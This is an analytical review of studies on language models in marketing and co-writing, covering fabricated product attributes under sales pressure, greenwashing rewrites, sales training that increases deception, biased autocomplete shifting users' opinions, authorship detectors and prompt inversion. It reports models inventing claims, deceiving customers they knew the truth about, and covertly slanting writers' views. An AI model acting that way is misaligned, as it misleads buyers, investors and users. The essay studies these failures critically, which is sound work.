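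They combined six honesty instructions, including a polite request, a strict rule and an appeal to ethics, with two kinds of sales pressure. The "win" prompt made beating competitors the only objective, and the "rival" prompt warned that any missing attribute would lose the sale. The table shows the percentage of added attributes that were fabricated.

| Pressure | No honesty instruction | With an honesty instruction |
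|---|---|---|
| Win | 82–99% | 43–93% |
| Rival | 65–88% | 52–83% |

The ranges cover all four models and, in the last column, all six wordings. Only a warning that false claims would lead to complaints and a penalty reduced fabrication substantially, and only with two of the models. Under the "win" prompt with this warning, fabrication fell to 48% for GPT-4.1 mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed at 72% for Llama 3.3 70B and 81% for Gemma 3 27B.

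These percentages are shares of the attributes a merchant added, so a merchant that added one false attribute and nothing else would score 100%, while one that added ten, five of them false, would score 50%. An attribute the merchant added without evidence, such as "waterproof", also did not count as a fabrication if it happened to match the hidden part of the record.

Yang and colleagues conclude that no wording reliably prevents lying, but the merchants had conflicting instructions. The "win" prompt included an instruction to "match or exceed what the top sellers list", which is impossible to do honestly when the product lacks those attributes. The "rival" prompt included an instruction to ignore generic disclaimers, and a model could reasonably take the honesty instruction for one. The results show that these models often followed sales instructions over honesty instructions, not that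 they would fabricate if simply prompted for an honest listing. Tang and colleagues never combined their accuracy sentence with their stronger sales pressure, so we don't know whether that sentence would have been effective under that pressure.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues simulated a platform that lowered a merchant's star rating when buyers complained. The lower rating by itself hardly changed the listings. Fabrication fell sharply when the researchers also told the merchant in a note that its last change had reduced its reputation and sales. They describe the result as self-interest rather than compliance, partly because a vaguer note at the same points had no effect. But the effective note also included an instruction to reverse the change. A model that was only following instructions would also have removed its latest false claim, so the experiment doesn't show whether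 the drop came from the model's self-interest or from the instruction in the prompt.

A false claim may also be a mistake, so *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) first checked that a model knew the truth. The researchers gave 18 models the role of a company's customer-service agent and asked a neutral question, such as whether a customer was entitled to a refund. They scored a conversation for deception only if the model had answered correctly. Some models rarely made false claims when they had only a business reason to deny the refund, while others did so in several kinds of cases. An explicit instruction to lie substantially increased deception in most models. The study tested conversation rather than copywriting, but it supports the conclusion that a commercial incentive affects some models much more than others.

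### Greenwashing with an accuracy limit

Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging It, Washing It*, asked GPT-4o mini to rewrite 100 European companies' reports on their emissions targets. The prompt told the model to "greenwash", meaning to make the company seem more environmentally responsible than it was. One version of the prompt added no limits. A second prohibited presenting plans as completed actions or targets as achieved results, and a third kept that prohibition and also required the original length.

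One company had written that it aimed to cut its use of refrigeration gas by 25%. With no limits, the model added that the company had already achieved a 10% reduction, which the original doesn't mention. With the accuracy limit, it added that the company was "implementing advanced energy-efficient technologies and optimizing our operational processes", which isn't in the original either. The model stayed close to the company's claim only with both the accuracy limit and a length limit.

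Chuang and colleagues report that several rewrites with the accuracy limit contained many fabricated claims, including invented percentages. They don't give a count, and elsewhere they say they saw completely false information only without the limit. The study is therefore good evidence that such failures can happen, but not of how often they do.

The prompt explains part of the problem. It called for "tangible actions and measurable progress" even when the company had reported none. The accuracy limit covered changes to existing plans and targets but did not clearly prohibit inventing a new action, so a model could follow it and still exaggerate. If the source lacks the concrete detail requested, a model must either leave the request unmet or make something up.

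The rewrites raised the reports' scores almost as much with the accuracy limit as without it. Another copy of GPT-4o mini rated the originals at 2.96 out of 5 on average, the accuracy-limited rewrites at 3.52 and the unlimited ones at 3.59. When the rewrites also had to keep their original length, the score was 3.20. Longer text, stronger verbs and vague promises seem to have raised the scores almost as much as invented achievements did. A model may rate its own style more highly, so human investors might be less impressed.

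### How training can create the tendency

A company could also train a model on what sells. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether this would make the model less truthful. They had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. Every prompt included an instruction to stay faithful to the source, such as a product description or a candidate's biography.

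The model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 electronics products, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. GPT-4o mini played all the customers, using short character descriptions (one was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*). The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, discarded the losing pitch and trained the model to produce the winning pitch and the reasoning that preceded it. The second method, text feedback, did the same but also trained the model to predict what each customer had said about the two pitches. This could teach the model which details customers liked, as well as which pitch won.

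Pitches for a Garmin watch case illustrate the possible effect of training. The pitch from the untrained Llama or Qwen model didn't mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it included "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description did not mention silicone. The instruction was the same each time, so the difference came from training or chance.

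El and Zou's headline findings are that 6.3% more sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and that a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. Each pair combines figures from different training runs. The sales and vote gains are percentage points above 50% in a direct contest with the untrained model, and the increases in deceptive marketing and disinformation are relative to that model's rates. The full results are below.

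| Training run | Sales gain | More deceptive marketing | Vote gain | More disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | 5.7% | 4.2 | 26.2% |
| Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | 14.0% | 4.9 | 26.2% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.1 | 57.1% | 2.4 | 22.3% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 0.5 | 39.6% | 3.0 | 26.8% |

In sales, deception increased most for Qwen, which gained almost no customers. That doesn't look much like a tradeoff between honesty and sales.

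The relative increases also make small changes look large. The 14.0% increase is a rise from 2.28% to 2.60% in the share of Llama's pitches flagged as deceptive, or about three more pitches in 1,024. These rates are averages of three passes by an LLM judge. In two of the passes, the rate was 2.54% both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the third. The judge was asked about unfair or deceptive business practices in general, not whether the pitch matched the product description.

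Better evidence comes from a repeat of the experiment in which the researchers replaced the characters with customers defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. After training with text feedback from this audience, Llama's rate of deceptive pitches rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and every pass after training showed more deception than any pass before it. However, election disinformation did not change on average across the training runs with this audience.

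El and Zou defined election disinformation narrowly, as any number or statistic that was not in the candidate's biography. They also counted populist language, such as promises to "take back" something or "fight for the people". Populist language increased after training with both audiences, by an average of 9.8% with the characters and 19.3% with the demographic profiles. In one example, an untrained model called the candidate a defender of the Constitution, while both trained versions warned of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". Training seems to have added an appeal to danger that the prompt had not requested. But the two versions were trained separately and used almost the same phrase, so it may well come from the candidate's biography, in which case training changed which parts of the biography the model emphasized.

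Real people also preferred the trained model's sales text. Thirty-eight participants compared Llama's product descriptions from before and after training with text feedback, and chose the trained version 56.2% of the time. The researchers did not test whether false claims caused this preference. Fewer than 3% of the descriptions were deceptive, so other changes probably explain most of it.

Commercial training doesn't always increase deception. The customer-service study also trained models on rewards that favoured the business. None of these rewards significantly increased deception, and rewards for honesty significantly reduced it. Together, the two studies suggest that training for sales can make a model less truthful, depending on the model, the audience and the reward.

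### From automated sellers to a marketer with a draft

*LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes an advertising system at Amazon, the closest of these cases to ordinary marketing. Claude Haiku wrote short search ads from a keyword and information about matching products, following rules that marketers had helped write. Human reviewers then accepted or rejected 150,000 of the ads.

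Reviewers rejected 2.79% of the 150,000 ad texts, and 13.92% of those rejections were for exaggerating a product's features or benefits. That is about 580 ads, or 0.4% of the total. The true rate is probably higher, because a check of a sample of the decisions found that 3% of the acceptances and 29% of the rejections were wrong. At those error rates, reviewers accepted about 4,400 ads they should have rejected and correctly rejected about 3,000. If exaggeration was equally common among the wrongly accepted ads, the true rate would be about 0.7%.

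In an earlier trial, reviewers reported exaggeration in 7% of cases, and the system often retrieved the wrong products, such as hockey items for people looking for Stanley water cups. Better product information may explain much of the improvement, since a model with the wrong facts can make unsuitable claims without any tendency to oversell. But Liu and colleagues also changed the writing instructions between the trials, and the 7% seems to be a share of keywords, each with several ads, rather than of individual texts.

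The low rate doesn't show that Claude Haiku is more honest than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Headlines could have no more than 30 characters, which left little room to list features. Reviewers also judged whether a claim was reasonable, while Tang and colleagues compared named fields with a record. Reviewers might accept a promise of "the best headphones for your workout" as reasonable, while the comparison with a record wouldn't count it as a claim.

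Unlike the seller agents, a marketer who asks once for a clearer version of a finished page supplies sentences as well as facts, gives no sales counts and can reject the result. The seller's copy presented the contact database as a product scraper only after several rounds of competition, and the first rewrite still described a seller database. But marketers also paste in competitors' pages, report which version sold best and ask for another attempt. Each of these steps makes the task more like the one in which Gemini exaggerated most.

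A person who knows the product can catch errors that an automated seller would publish. How often this happens is unknown, because none of these studies measured exaggeration in copy that a marketer and a model edited together. Writers in the British study of opinion paragraphs left most AI text unchanged, but marketers may check specifications more carefully than volunteers check a paragraph about politics.

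Co-writing also complicates what counts as evidence. If the marketer's notes don't mention the material of a watch case and the model adds "silicone", the model has made an unsupported claim. If the marketer knows that the case is silicone and keeps the word, the published claim is well supported. If the marketer doesn't know and keeps it anyway, the model introduced the exaggeration and the marketer failed to remove it. If the notes wrongly say "silicone", a model that follows them faithfully will repeat the error. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs to know what the model received, what the marketer knew, and what the case is made of.

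## How a model's suggestions change the writer

The comparisons so far have varied the model or the prompt while treating the writer's views as fixed. But those views may change during the writing, and a tool that suggests sentences can influence how they change. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) calls this influence latent persuasion. A model that produces some opinions more often than others can shift what people write and think, often without their noticing and even if nobody intended it.

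In one experiment, 1,506 people in the United States were asked to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote alone. The rest used a GPT-3 assistant that suggested a continuation about 1.5 seconds after they stopped typing. They could accept it word by word, request another or ignore it. For one group of these writers, a hidden prompt told the model to explain why social media is good for society, and for the other, why it is bad.

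Independent judges labelled the opinion in each sentence. The control group argued that social media is good in 28% of its sentences and bad in 38%. Jakesch and colleagues report that writers with the supportive assistant were 2.04 times more likely than the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios. If so, the share of favourable sentences rose from 28% to about 44%, not to the 57% that a literal reading of "2.04 times more likely" would give.

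In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the supportive assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The critical assistant moved answers the other way. These shifts were about 0.2 standard deviations, less than half the shifts in the posts (0.5), so some of the slant in the posts probably didn't reflect the writers' own opinions.

Paid participants might accept suggestions just to finish sooner. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the assistants shifted posts by an average of 0.38 when people took less than 160 seconds, and by 0.20 when they took four to six minutes, which is ample time to write five sentences. This suggests that haste explains some of the effect but not all of it. However, participants chose how long to take, and people with firm views might both write for longer and resist suggestions. Randomly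 assigned time limits would be a better test.

Few people noticed the slant. The assistant's suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of the people whose view it supported and 30% of those whose view it opposed.

### Writing with suggestions or just reading them

The control group saw no suggestions, so this experiment can't separate the effect of writing with a model from the effect of reading its arguments. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, in one of two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. They preregistered both experiments, recording their plans in advance. The table follows Dolan's (2026) account in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

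| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Topic | Standardized testing | Death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking |
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Opinions measured | After writing | Weeks before writing, and after |
| Additional test | Static list of arguments | Warnings about bias |

In the first experiment, the assistant's suggestions favoured standardized testing. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to that position than people who wrote alone. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing, and their opinions moved less.

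Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people working the biased viewpoints into their own text. The comparison supports this, but the groups also differed in when and how often they saw the arguments. One group read a list once at the start, which is easy to forget, while the other saw suggestions at every pause. A fairer comparison would show the same sentences at the same moments without letting the writer insert them.

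Dolan reports that attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggested words. In the same article, Williams-Ceci makes the weaker claim that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which may just mean that they were counted in the average. If their attitudes hadn't shifted at all, the other 70% would have had to shift by about 0.64 to produce the average of 0.45. Separate results for the two groups would help settle whether people who accepted no words shifted too.

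In the second experiment, people who wrote with a biased assistant moved from their earlier opinions toward its position, while the control group did not. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example in which a writer types "In my view" and the assistant continues that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

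The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither disclosure reduced the shift. Warnings also failed to change how writers treated AI paragraphs in the study by Röttger and colleagues. Science News reports that about three quarters of the participants given an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

The experiments measured only short-term effects and did not identify why people's opinions shifted. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or just have the assistant's arguments fresh in mind. In the last case, the shift should fade fairly quickly.

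### From forming ideas to judging suggestions

In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a similarly opinionated assistant. The researchers replayed each session on screen, paused it at important moments and asked what the writer had been thinking.

The writers began by recalling experiences and forming ideas, but a suggestion often appeared before they had finished. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one of them said. "I'm reading the sentence." They were deciding whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out what they thought.

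Agreeing with a suggested sentence takes less effort than composing one, and writers often had a low standard for what they accepted. One person accepted sentences because they didn't contradict the planned argument. Another had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Writers then reworded the accepted sentences or added examples from their own lives, but usually kept the main idea. Bhat and colleagues call this pattern reactive writing.

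Even rejected suggestions sometimes influenced which points people discussed. Two people who disliked the assistant's positive suggestions wrote arguments against them.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant accepted about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. The researchers estimated that the control group's natural pauses would have left suggestions on screen for only 72 seconds, so people with an assistant seem to have spent much of the time they saved reading them.

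When a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness, the odds that the essay covered that topic were about four times as high. When only the words the writer typed were counted, the odds were 1.65 times as high. These figures probably overstate the influence, because a model tends to suggest more about a topic the writer has already started on. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is firmer evidence. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their text to addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did.

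### The researchers supplied the slant

In both persuasion studies, the researchers made the assistant biased, and neither study included an assistant with no instruction to take a side. The results therefore show how a biased assistant influences a writer, but not whether models have that bias by default.

When a writer argued strongly against the intended view, GPT-3's suggestions began to follow the writer's opinion, so Jakesch and colleagues inserted a hidden reminder just before the writer's latest sentence. Even with the reminder, only 62% of the suggestions that completed a sentence the writer had begun supported the intended view, compared with 86% of whole suggested sentences. The slant came from hidden instructions of the kind a company could write, and the model's tendency to follow the writer partly counteracted them.

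*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral assistant. In the study, 123 students wrote a career plan for a fictional graduate, using biographies that differed only in the graduate's name and pronouns. A program measured the share of sentences that described independence, ambition or achievement ("agentic" language). The gap in the table is the share in plans for men minus the share in plans for women.

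| | No AI | Neutral assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in agentic language | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Essays recommending a job stereotyped for the graduate's gender | 45% | 39% | 71% |

The biased assistant increased stereotyping, and none of the students who used it reported anything unusual. The neutral assistant did not increase it, so having an assistant was not enough to cause the effect. However, the neutral assistant's system prompt told the model to suggest careers based only on the graduate's experience and skills, which discourages stereotyping. The result is therefore little evidence of how the same model would affect writers without such an instruction.

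Evidence from conversations also suggests that deliberate steering matters more than a model's defaults. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, randomly assigned American voters to discuss a policy issue with a model. Voters' attitudes moved over 10 percentage points more when the model was told to argue for one side than when it was not. Conversations without that instruction had no detectable effect, and the results ruled out the smallest effect the researchers had registered in advance as meaningful.

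*DeliberationBench* (2026) found that conversations with models shifted beliefs in much the same way as deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss an issue after receiving balanced information. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual opinions changed by an average of 0.94 points on one set of questions and 1.30 on another. These averages ignore direction, so they aren't evidence that the models pushed people to one side. People's opinions may have changed simply because they had thought about the issue.

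The tweet experiment by Tsirtsis and colleagues showed that models slant political edits without being asked to. None of these studies tests whether that default slant is strong enough to change the opinions of the people whose text the models edit.

### How a prompt can carry the model's slant

If suggestions change the writer, they can also change what the writer asks for next. Suppose someone starts a calm post about a proposed road toll. The model suggests a sentence about local shops closing, and the writer accepts it. The writer now sees the toll as more of a threat and tells the model, "Warn people what this will do to our high street." The model responds with a fear appeal.

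Suppose a model suggests a fear appeal and the writer then asks for one. An investigator who has only that request might resample the text with it and with a neutral request. The fear appeal appears mostly with the original request, so the investigator attributes it to the writer. The comparison correctly measures the effect of the request, but the idea for the request came from the model.

The evidence for this chain is uneven. The persuasion experiments support the first step, in which suggestions change the writer. For the last step, from instruction to text, *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that when users ask for one-sided writing, the text's stance mostly reflects compliance with the request. The middle step, in which a changed writer gives the model different instructions, lacks a direct test. Students in the career-plan experiment wrote between 3 and 15 prompts each, but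 in their main analysis Hossain and colleagues compared the essays, not the prompts.

Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, provides the mathematics for this problem. A person's first prompt cannot depend on the model's replies, but every later prompt can. When people use two different models, the difference in results therefore has two parts:

total difference = performance effect + composition effect

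The performance effect is the difference between the two models' results when both receive the prompts people wrote to the first model. The composition effect is the change in the second model's results when it instead receives the prompts its own users wrote. In Li's example, a model that writes better emails has a lower success rate (81.1% against 86.65%) because its users trust it with harder emails.

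The same calculation works for framing. In this invented example, models A and B respond to instructions identically, but B's early suggestions lead more people to write alarming instructions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who write an alarming instruction | 20% | 50% |
| Fear appeals after an alarming instruction | 60% | 60% |
| Fear appeals after a plain instruction | 10% | 10% |
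| Fear appeals overall | 20% | 35% |

A test that gives both models the same prompts shows no difference, so the performance effect is zero and all 15 points belong to the composition effect. These points reach the text through the users' instructions, but they would not have appeared if those users had worked with model A from the start.

For a fear appeal that followed an alarming instruction to model B, the excess fraction for the instruction is (60 − 10) / 60, or 83%. But 60% of the alarming instructions are in excess of what model A's users would have written. Multiplying the two gives 50%, so about half of these fear appeals depended on B's early suggestions, if those suggestions never discouraged an alarming instruction and didn't affect the text in any other way. Someone who reports only the 83% will blame the user for framing that, about half the time, would not exist without B's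 suggestions.

People can also influence the model. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), 266 people either discussed controversial topics with a chatbot or read a fixed statement. The people's opinions barely changed, but the chatbot's stance moved substantially toward theirs. An investigator who sees only the chatbot's last reply could mistake the person's slant for the model's.

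Over several exchanges, an early difference in slant may fade or grow. Suppose slant in a reply produces half as much slant in the next prompt, and slant in a prompt produces 80% as much in the next reply. Each round then preserves 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, of the difference, which soon disappears. Li shows in a simplified model that if this product exceeds 1, early differences grow and comparisons between models become less precise as conversations get longer.

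### Randomizing the early suggestions

An experiment could test the missing step by randomizing the early suggestions and comparing the later prompts. Writers would begin a post on a political issue with suggestions from a deliberately slanted assistant, an ordinary assistant, or neither. Everyone would then write an instruction asking a model to finish the post. Raters who didn't know which help each person had received would score the instructions for slant and fear appeals. Any difference between the groups beyond chance would come from the suggestions.

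Attribution requires the ordinary assistant because comparing it with no assistance shows what the model does without an instruction to take a side. Comparing the slanted assistant with no assistance shows what a hidden instruction could do to people's later prompts.

The researchers would also need to separate the instruction's effect from the draft's. If the draft already contains an alarming sentence, the model may continue in the same tone whatever the writer asks for. The researchers could run every instruction many times with both the writer's own draft and a standard one. Differences that remain with the standard draft must come through the instruction. To see whether the change lasted, they could ask the writers to start a new post on the same issue a week later, without suggestions.

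Each writer supplies only one first instruction, so running that instruction repeatedly can't replace recruiting more people. If an ordinary assistant raised the share of alarming instructions from 20% to 25%, the researchers would need about 1,100 writers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Detecting a rise to 50%, as in the invented example, would take only about 40 per group.

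### Does endorsing a sentence make it the writer's own?

One might object that where a sentence came from stops mattering once the writer has read it and agreed with it. People take most of their arguments from others. A politician who agrees with a speechwriter's draft and delivers it has adopted the opinion, and few listeners would attribute it to the speechwriter. Most of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control for this reason. One acknowledged moving away from a neutral stance but was comfortable with that because they could always take a suggestion back.

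The 2023 survey suggests that this view is reasonable for most participants. With the supportive assistant, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% without any assistant. If the assistant turned nobody against social media, it accounts for 10 of those 45 percentage points, which means that about 22% of the participants who called social media good for society did so because of the assistant and the other 78% would have said so without it.

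However, endorsement is weaker evidence when the suggestions have influenced the judgement behind it. Each participant used a randomly assigned assistant, which partly determined the opinion they later endorsed. Two of the interviewed writers also came to trust the assistant so much that they began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end. Most participants thought their assistant was balanced, whereas a politician usually knows which side the speechwriter is on.

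In the experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, telling people about the assistant's bias afterwards did not reduce the shift in their opinions. If ignorance of the bias were the whole problem, this disclosure should have made some of them reconsider. People may have endorsed their new opinions and stood by them after learning about the bias, or they may still have lacked the arguments they might have thought of without the assistant. The result fits both explanations. A better test would show writers equally good suggestions from an assistant with the opposite slant and let them revise. Those who kept their original sentences would have a much stronger claim to them as their own.

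Even then, endorsement would show whose opinion the sentence expresses, but not who introduced the framing. Mor Naaman, who worked on both persuasion studies, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help, so that he knows "the seed" of the idea is his. This also gives him a first draft to compare with the final text.

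## What can be inferred from the finished text alone

Most readers of a co-written text never see the writer's first draft, the prompt or the model's other suggestions. Suppose someone reads a post about the road toll that warns, "Our high street will be dead within a year", and suspects AI was involved. The reader may wonder whether a model wrote those words, whether a model supplied the idea that shops will close, or whether someone told a model to frighten people.

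The wording and the idea behind it can come from different sources. A writer might have thought of the closures and typed a dull sentence about them, which a model then sharpened into a fear appeal without being asked. *D2C-Routing* (2026) makes a similar distinction between wording and content, sorting texts into four groups by whether a person or a model supplied each. A single score for how AI-like a text seems can't separate these groups, and even knowing the right group wouldn't show what anyone had asked for.

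### Which words a model wrote

Many detectors rely on models' tendency to choose more predictable words than people do. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text*, score each token (a word or part of one) on this basis. Single-token scores are very noisy, so the method averages each score with those of neighbouring tokens, giving the nearest the most weight.

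They tested the method on artificial mixtures, in which a model continued passages by people, and on 1,445 stories and essays from real sessions in which volunteers could accept, reject or revise GPT-3's suggestions. The table shows the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen token from the model scores higher than a randomly chosen token from the person, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| Method | Artificial mixtures | Real co-writing |
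|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues' averaged scores | 0.84–0.89 | 0.77 |
| DeBERTa, trained to label tokens | 0.74–0.83 | 0.49 |
| SenPred, labels whole sentences | 0.53–0.77 | 0.69 |
| SegFormer, labels whole sentences | 0.62–0.89 | 0.52 |

DeBERTa did no better than guessing on the real sessions, probably because they differed so much from its training data. The sentence-level methods also assume that each sentence has one author, but people often accept half a suggestion or change a few words of it.

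Averaging also makes the best method less useful for studying framing, which may depend on a single word. In a separate test with a small model, unaveraged scores had an AUC of only 0.53 to 0.61. The method might identify a paragraph as a model's work, but it could provide very little evidence of who chose "revolutionize" in a sentence that a person otherwise wrote.

In *MixDetect*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on human texts that models had edited. For each word, it estimates whether a model changed it and how large the change was. Its AUC for finding the edited words was 0.885, which is compatible with catching 80% of them while wrongly flagging 20% of the others. If a model had changed one word in ten, a detector with those rates would flag 8 edited words and 18 unedited ones in every 100 words of text, so only 31% of the flagged words would be the model's.

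The detector also can't mark deletions, because a deleted word has no position in the finished text. This is a serious gap in detecting persuasive framing. When Claude Haiku dropped "perhaps" from a student's essay, it strengthened a claim without adding a word that a detector could flag.

Later editing by people makes the text's origin even harder to infer. When professional writers edited AI texts, the detector's overall score for AI editing fell in 97% of cases, compared with only 67% in another set of expert edits. The professionals' edits lowered the score by 0.309 in passages they changed and by 0.106 in passages they left alone, so rewriting one sentence can make a model's untouched sentence look more human. Bao and colleagues advise against basing high-stakes authorship decisions on the detector alone.

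### Who supplied the idea

Peer review is a useful setting for studying the origin of ideas because each review makes separate criticisms of a known paper. In *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) collected 12,660 human reviews of 4,057 scientific papers, nearly all from before capable chatbots existed. They had GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek paraphrase the reviews, expand a few of a reviewer's criticisms into a full review, or write a new review from the paper alone.

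GPT-4o labelled each sentence in the paraphrased and expanded reviews as human, hybrid or AI, depending on whether its point followed fully, partly or not at all from what the human had written. It attributed 5.5–8.8% of sentences to AI even when the models had only been asked to paraphrase. Some of these labels may be wrong, but the result fits the evidence that models asked to edit a text also change what it claims.

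Zou and colleagues trained a detector to predict these labels from the sentence, its neighbours and the paper. Its F1 score, which combines how many cases a detector finds with how often it is right, was 92–94 out of 100. When they had GPT-4o rewrite the models' sentences as short, plain statements to remove stylistic clues, the score fell to 66–68. Much of the detector's original success therefore came from recognizing who wrote the words.

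Even 66–68 may be too high, because the original human reviews kept their own style and the detector could still learn to associate natural human prose with human ideas.

The detector also relied on neighbouring sentences as a shortcut. It scored 0.96 (out of 1) when the sentences before and after the target had the same origin as each other, and 0.53 when they didn't. Replacing these neighbours with sentences from an unrelated review hardly changed the score if the replacements had the same label as the target, but lowered it to 0.32 if they had a different label. The detector therefore performs worst where a person's ideas and a model's alternate, which is common in co-writing.

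The content of the ideas did differ. GPT-4o classified 83% of the AI insights as either generic to the field or already stated in the paper, compared with 40% of the human ones. Outside knowledge accounted for 28% of human insights and 3% of AI insights. A remark about a particular shop that closed after an earlier toll might therefore have come from a person. But the models that produced these AI insights had only the paper, and a writing tool with web search could find the shop too.

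### How persuasion by models differs from persuasion by people

Detecting persuasive framing in a text is a separate task from identifying who wrote it. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues built a benchmark, Persuaficial, to compare persuasive writing by humans and models (*Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, 2026). They took persuasive passages in six languages; the English ones came from news articles, diplomats' posts and Reddit arguments. Four models paraphrased each passage, made its persuasion subtler or stronger, or wrote a new persuasive text from a one-sentence summary, producing about 65,000 texts.

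Four models then judged whether texts were persuasive. The table gives the results for English, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Persuasive texts | Average change in F1 from human-written texts | F1 of GPT-4.1 mini on news |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | – | 0.74 |
| Paraphrased | −0.7% | 0.70 |
| Made subtler | −20.4% | 0.40 |
| Made stronger | +5.3% | 0.81 |
| Written from a summary | +9.8% | 0.90 |

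Persuasion in model-written text is easier to detect than in human-written text when the prompt simply asks for persuasion, and harder when the prompt asks for subtlety. The subtler versions still appear to be persuasive, since annotators who checked 400 of the generated English texts found that nearly all met the persuasion criteria.

These scores are less impressive than they look. Half the texts in each test were persuasive, so a detector that called every text persuasive would score 0.67. On the human-written Reddit arguments, none of the four detectors scored noticeably higher.

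The AI texts had more varied vocabulary, less repetition and fewer function words such as "the" and "of". Modzelewski and colleagues didn't try to separate these differences from general differences between AI and human writing, so these features are better clues to whether AI wrote the text than to whether the persuasion came from the model or the prompt.

Other differences depended on the instruction. Requests for stronger persuasion produced more comparatives and superlatives, and requests for subtlety produced more uses of "might". So an instruction can leave traces in the text, but people also write superlatives such as "the worst decision in decades" without AI help.

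### Working back from the text to the prompt

Prompt inversion is an attempt to recover a prompt from a model's output. In principle, it ranks every possible prompt by a simple rule:

probability of the prompt given the text ∝ probability of the text given the prompt × probability of the prompt beforehand

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Anyone with access to the model can calculate the middle term for any one prompt, but there are far too many prompts to try. Researchers therefore train a second model, an inverter, on many pairs of prompts and outputs to guess the prompt directly from the output.

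In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) give the inverter the model's next-token probabilities as well as the text, because the probabilities of tokens the model didn't choose also contain clues about the prompt. Their method collects the probabilities over as many as 64 steps, in compressed form.

With Llama 2 Chat, the method recovered 51% of prompts word for word when they resembled the training data. It recovered about 60% of an unfamiliar set of coding requests but only 13% of an unfamiliar set of conversational ones. System prompts were much harder to recover, with a token overlap of 34–38% between the real and recovered versions, compared with 89% for the prompts that resembled the training data.

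A finished text doesn't include these probabilities, so a reader can't use this method. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) need only one response when recovering a prompt. They generate many texts with the target model, reverse the order of the tokens, and train an inverter to predict each preceding token. Given a response, the inverter continues backwards into the prompt. Training it takes many queries to the target model and a few hundred example prompts.

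Suhail and colleagues report an "exact" score of 65% for a small Qwen model and 17% for responses from Llama 2, using prompts of about 25–30 tokens. The 65% can't be the share of prompts recovered word for word, because those prompts alone would bring the average token overlap to at least 65%, and it was 64%. The score may instead count individual tokens in the right place, so it shouldn't be compared with the 51% from Nazir and colleagues.

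*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents another text-based method, which requires full access to the model's parameters. It recovered about 10% of user prompts exactly and 0.4% of system prompts, even with eight outputs for each system prompt.

Recovering most of a prompt may not reveal whether it asked for the framing. Suppose the real prompt was "Write a frightening post about what the road toll will do to our high street" and the inverter returns the same sentence without "frightening". The overlap is 97%, but the missing word is the evidence that the user requested the framing. The topic is easy to recover because it recurs throughout the text, while the requested tone may have left few traces.

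Inversion also has a limit that better training can't remove, because different prompts can produce the same text. Ye and colleagues give the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both produce "2". The toll post could come from a request for a frightening post, a request to polish a draft that was already frightening, or a plain request combined with a system prompt that calls for urgency. If all three make the text equally likely, the only basis for favouring one is how likely it was beforehand.

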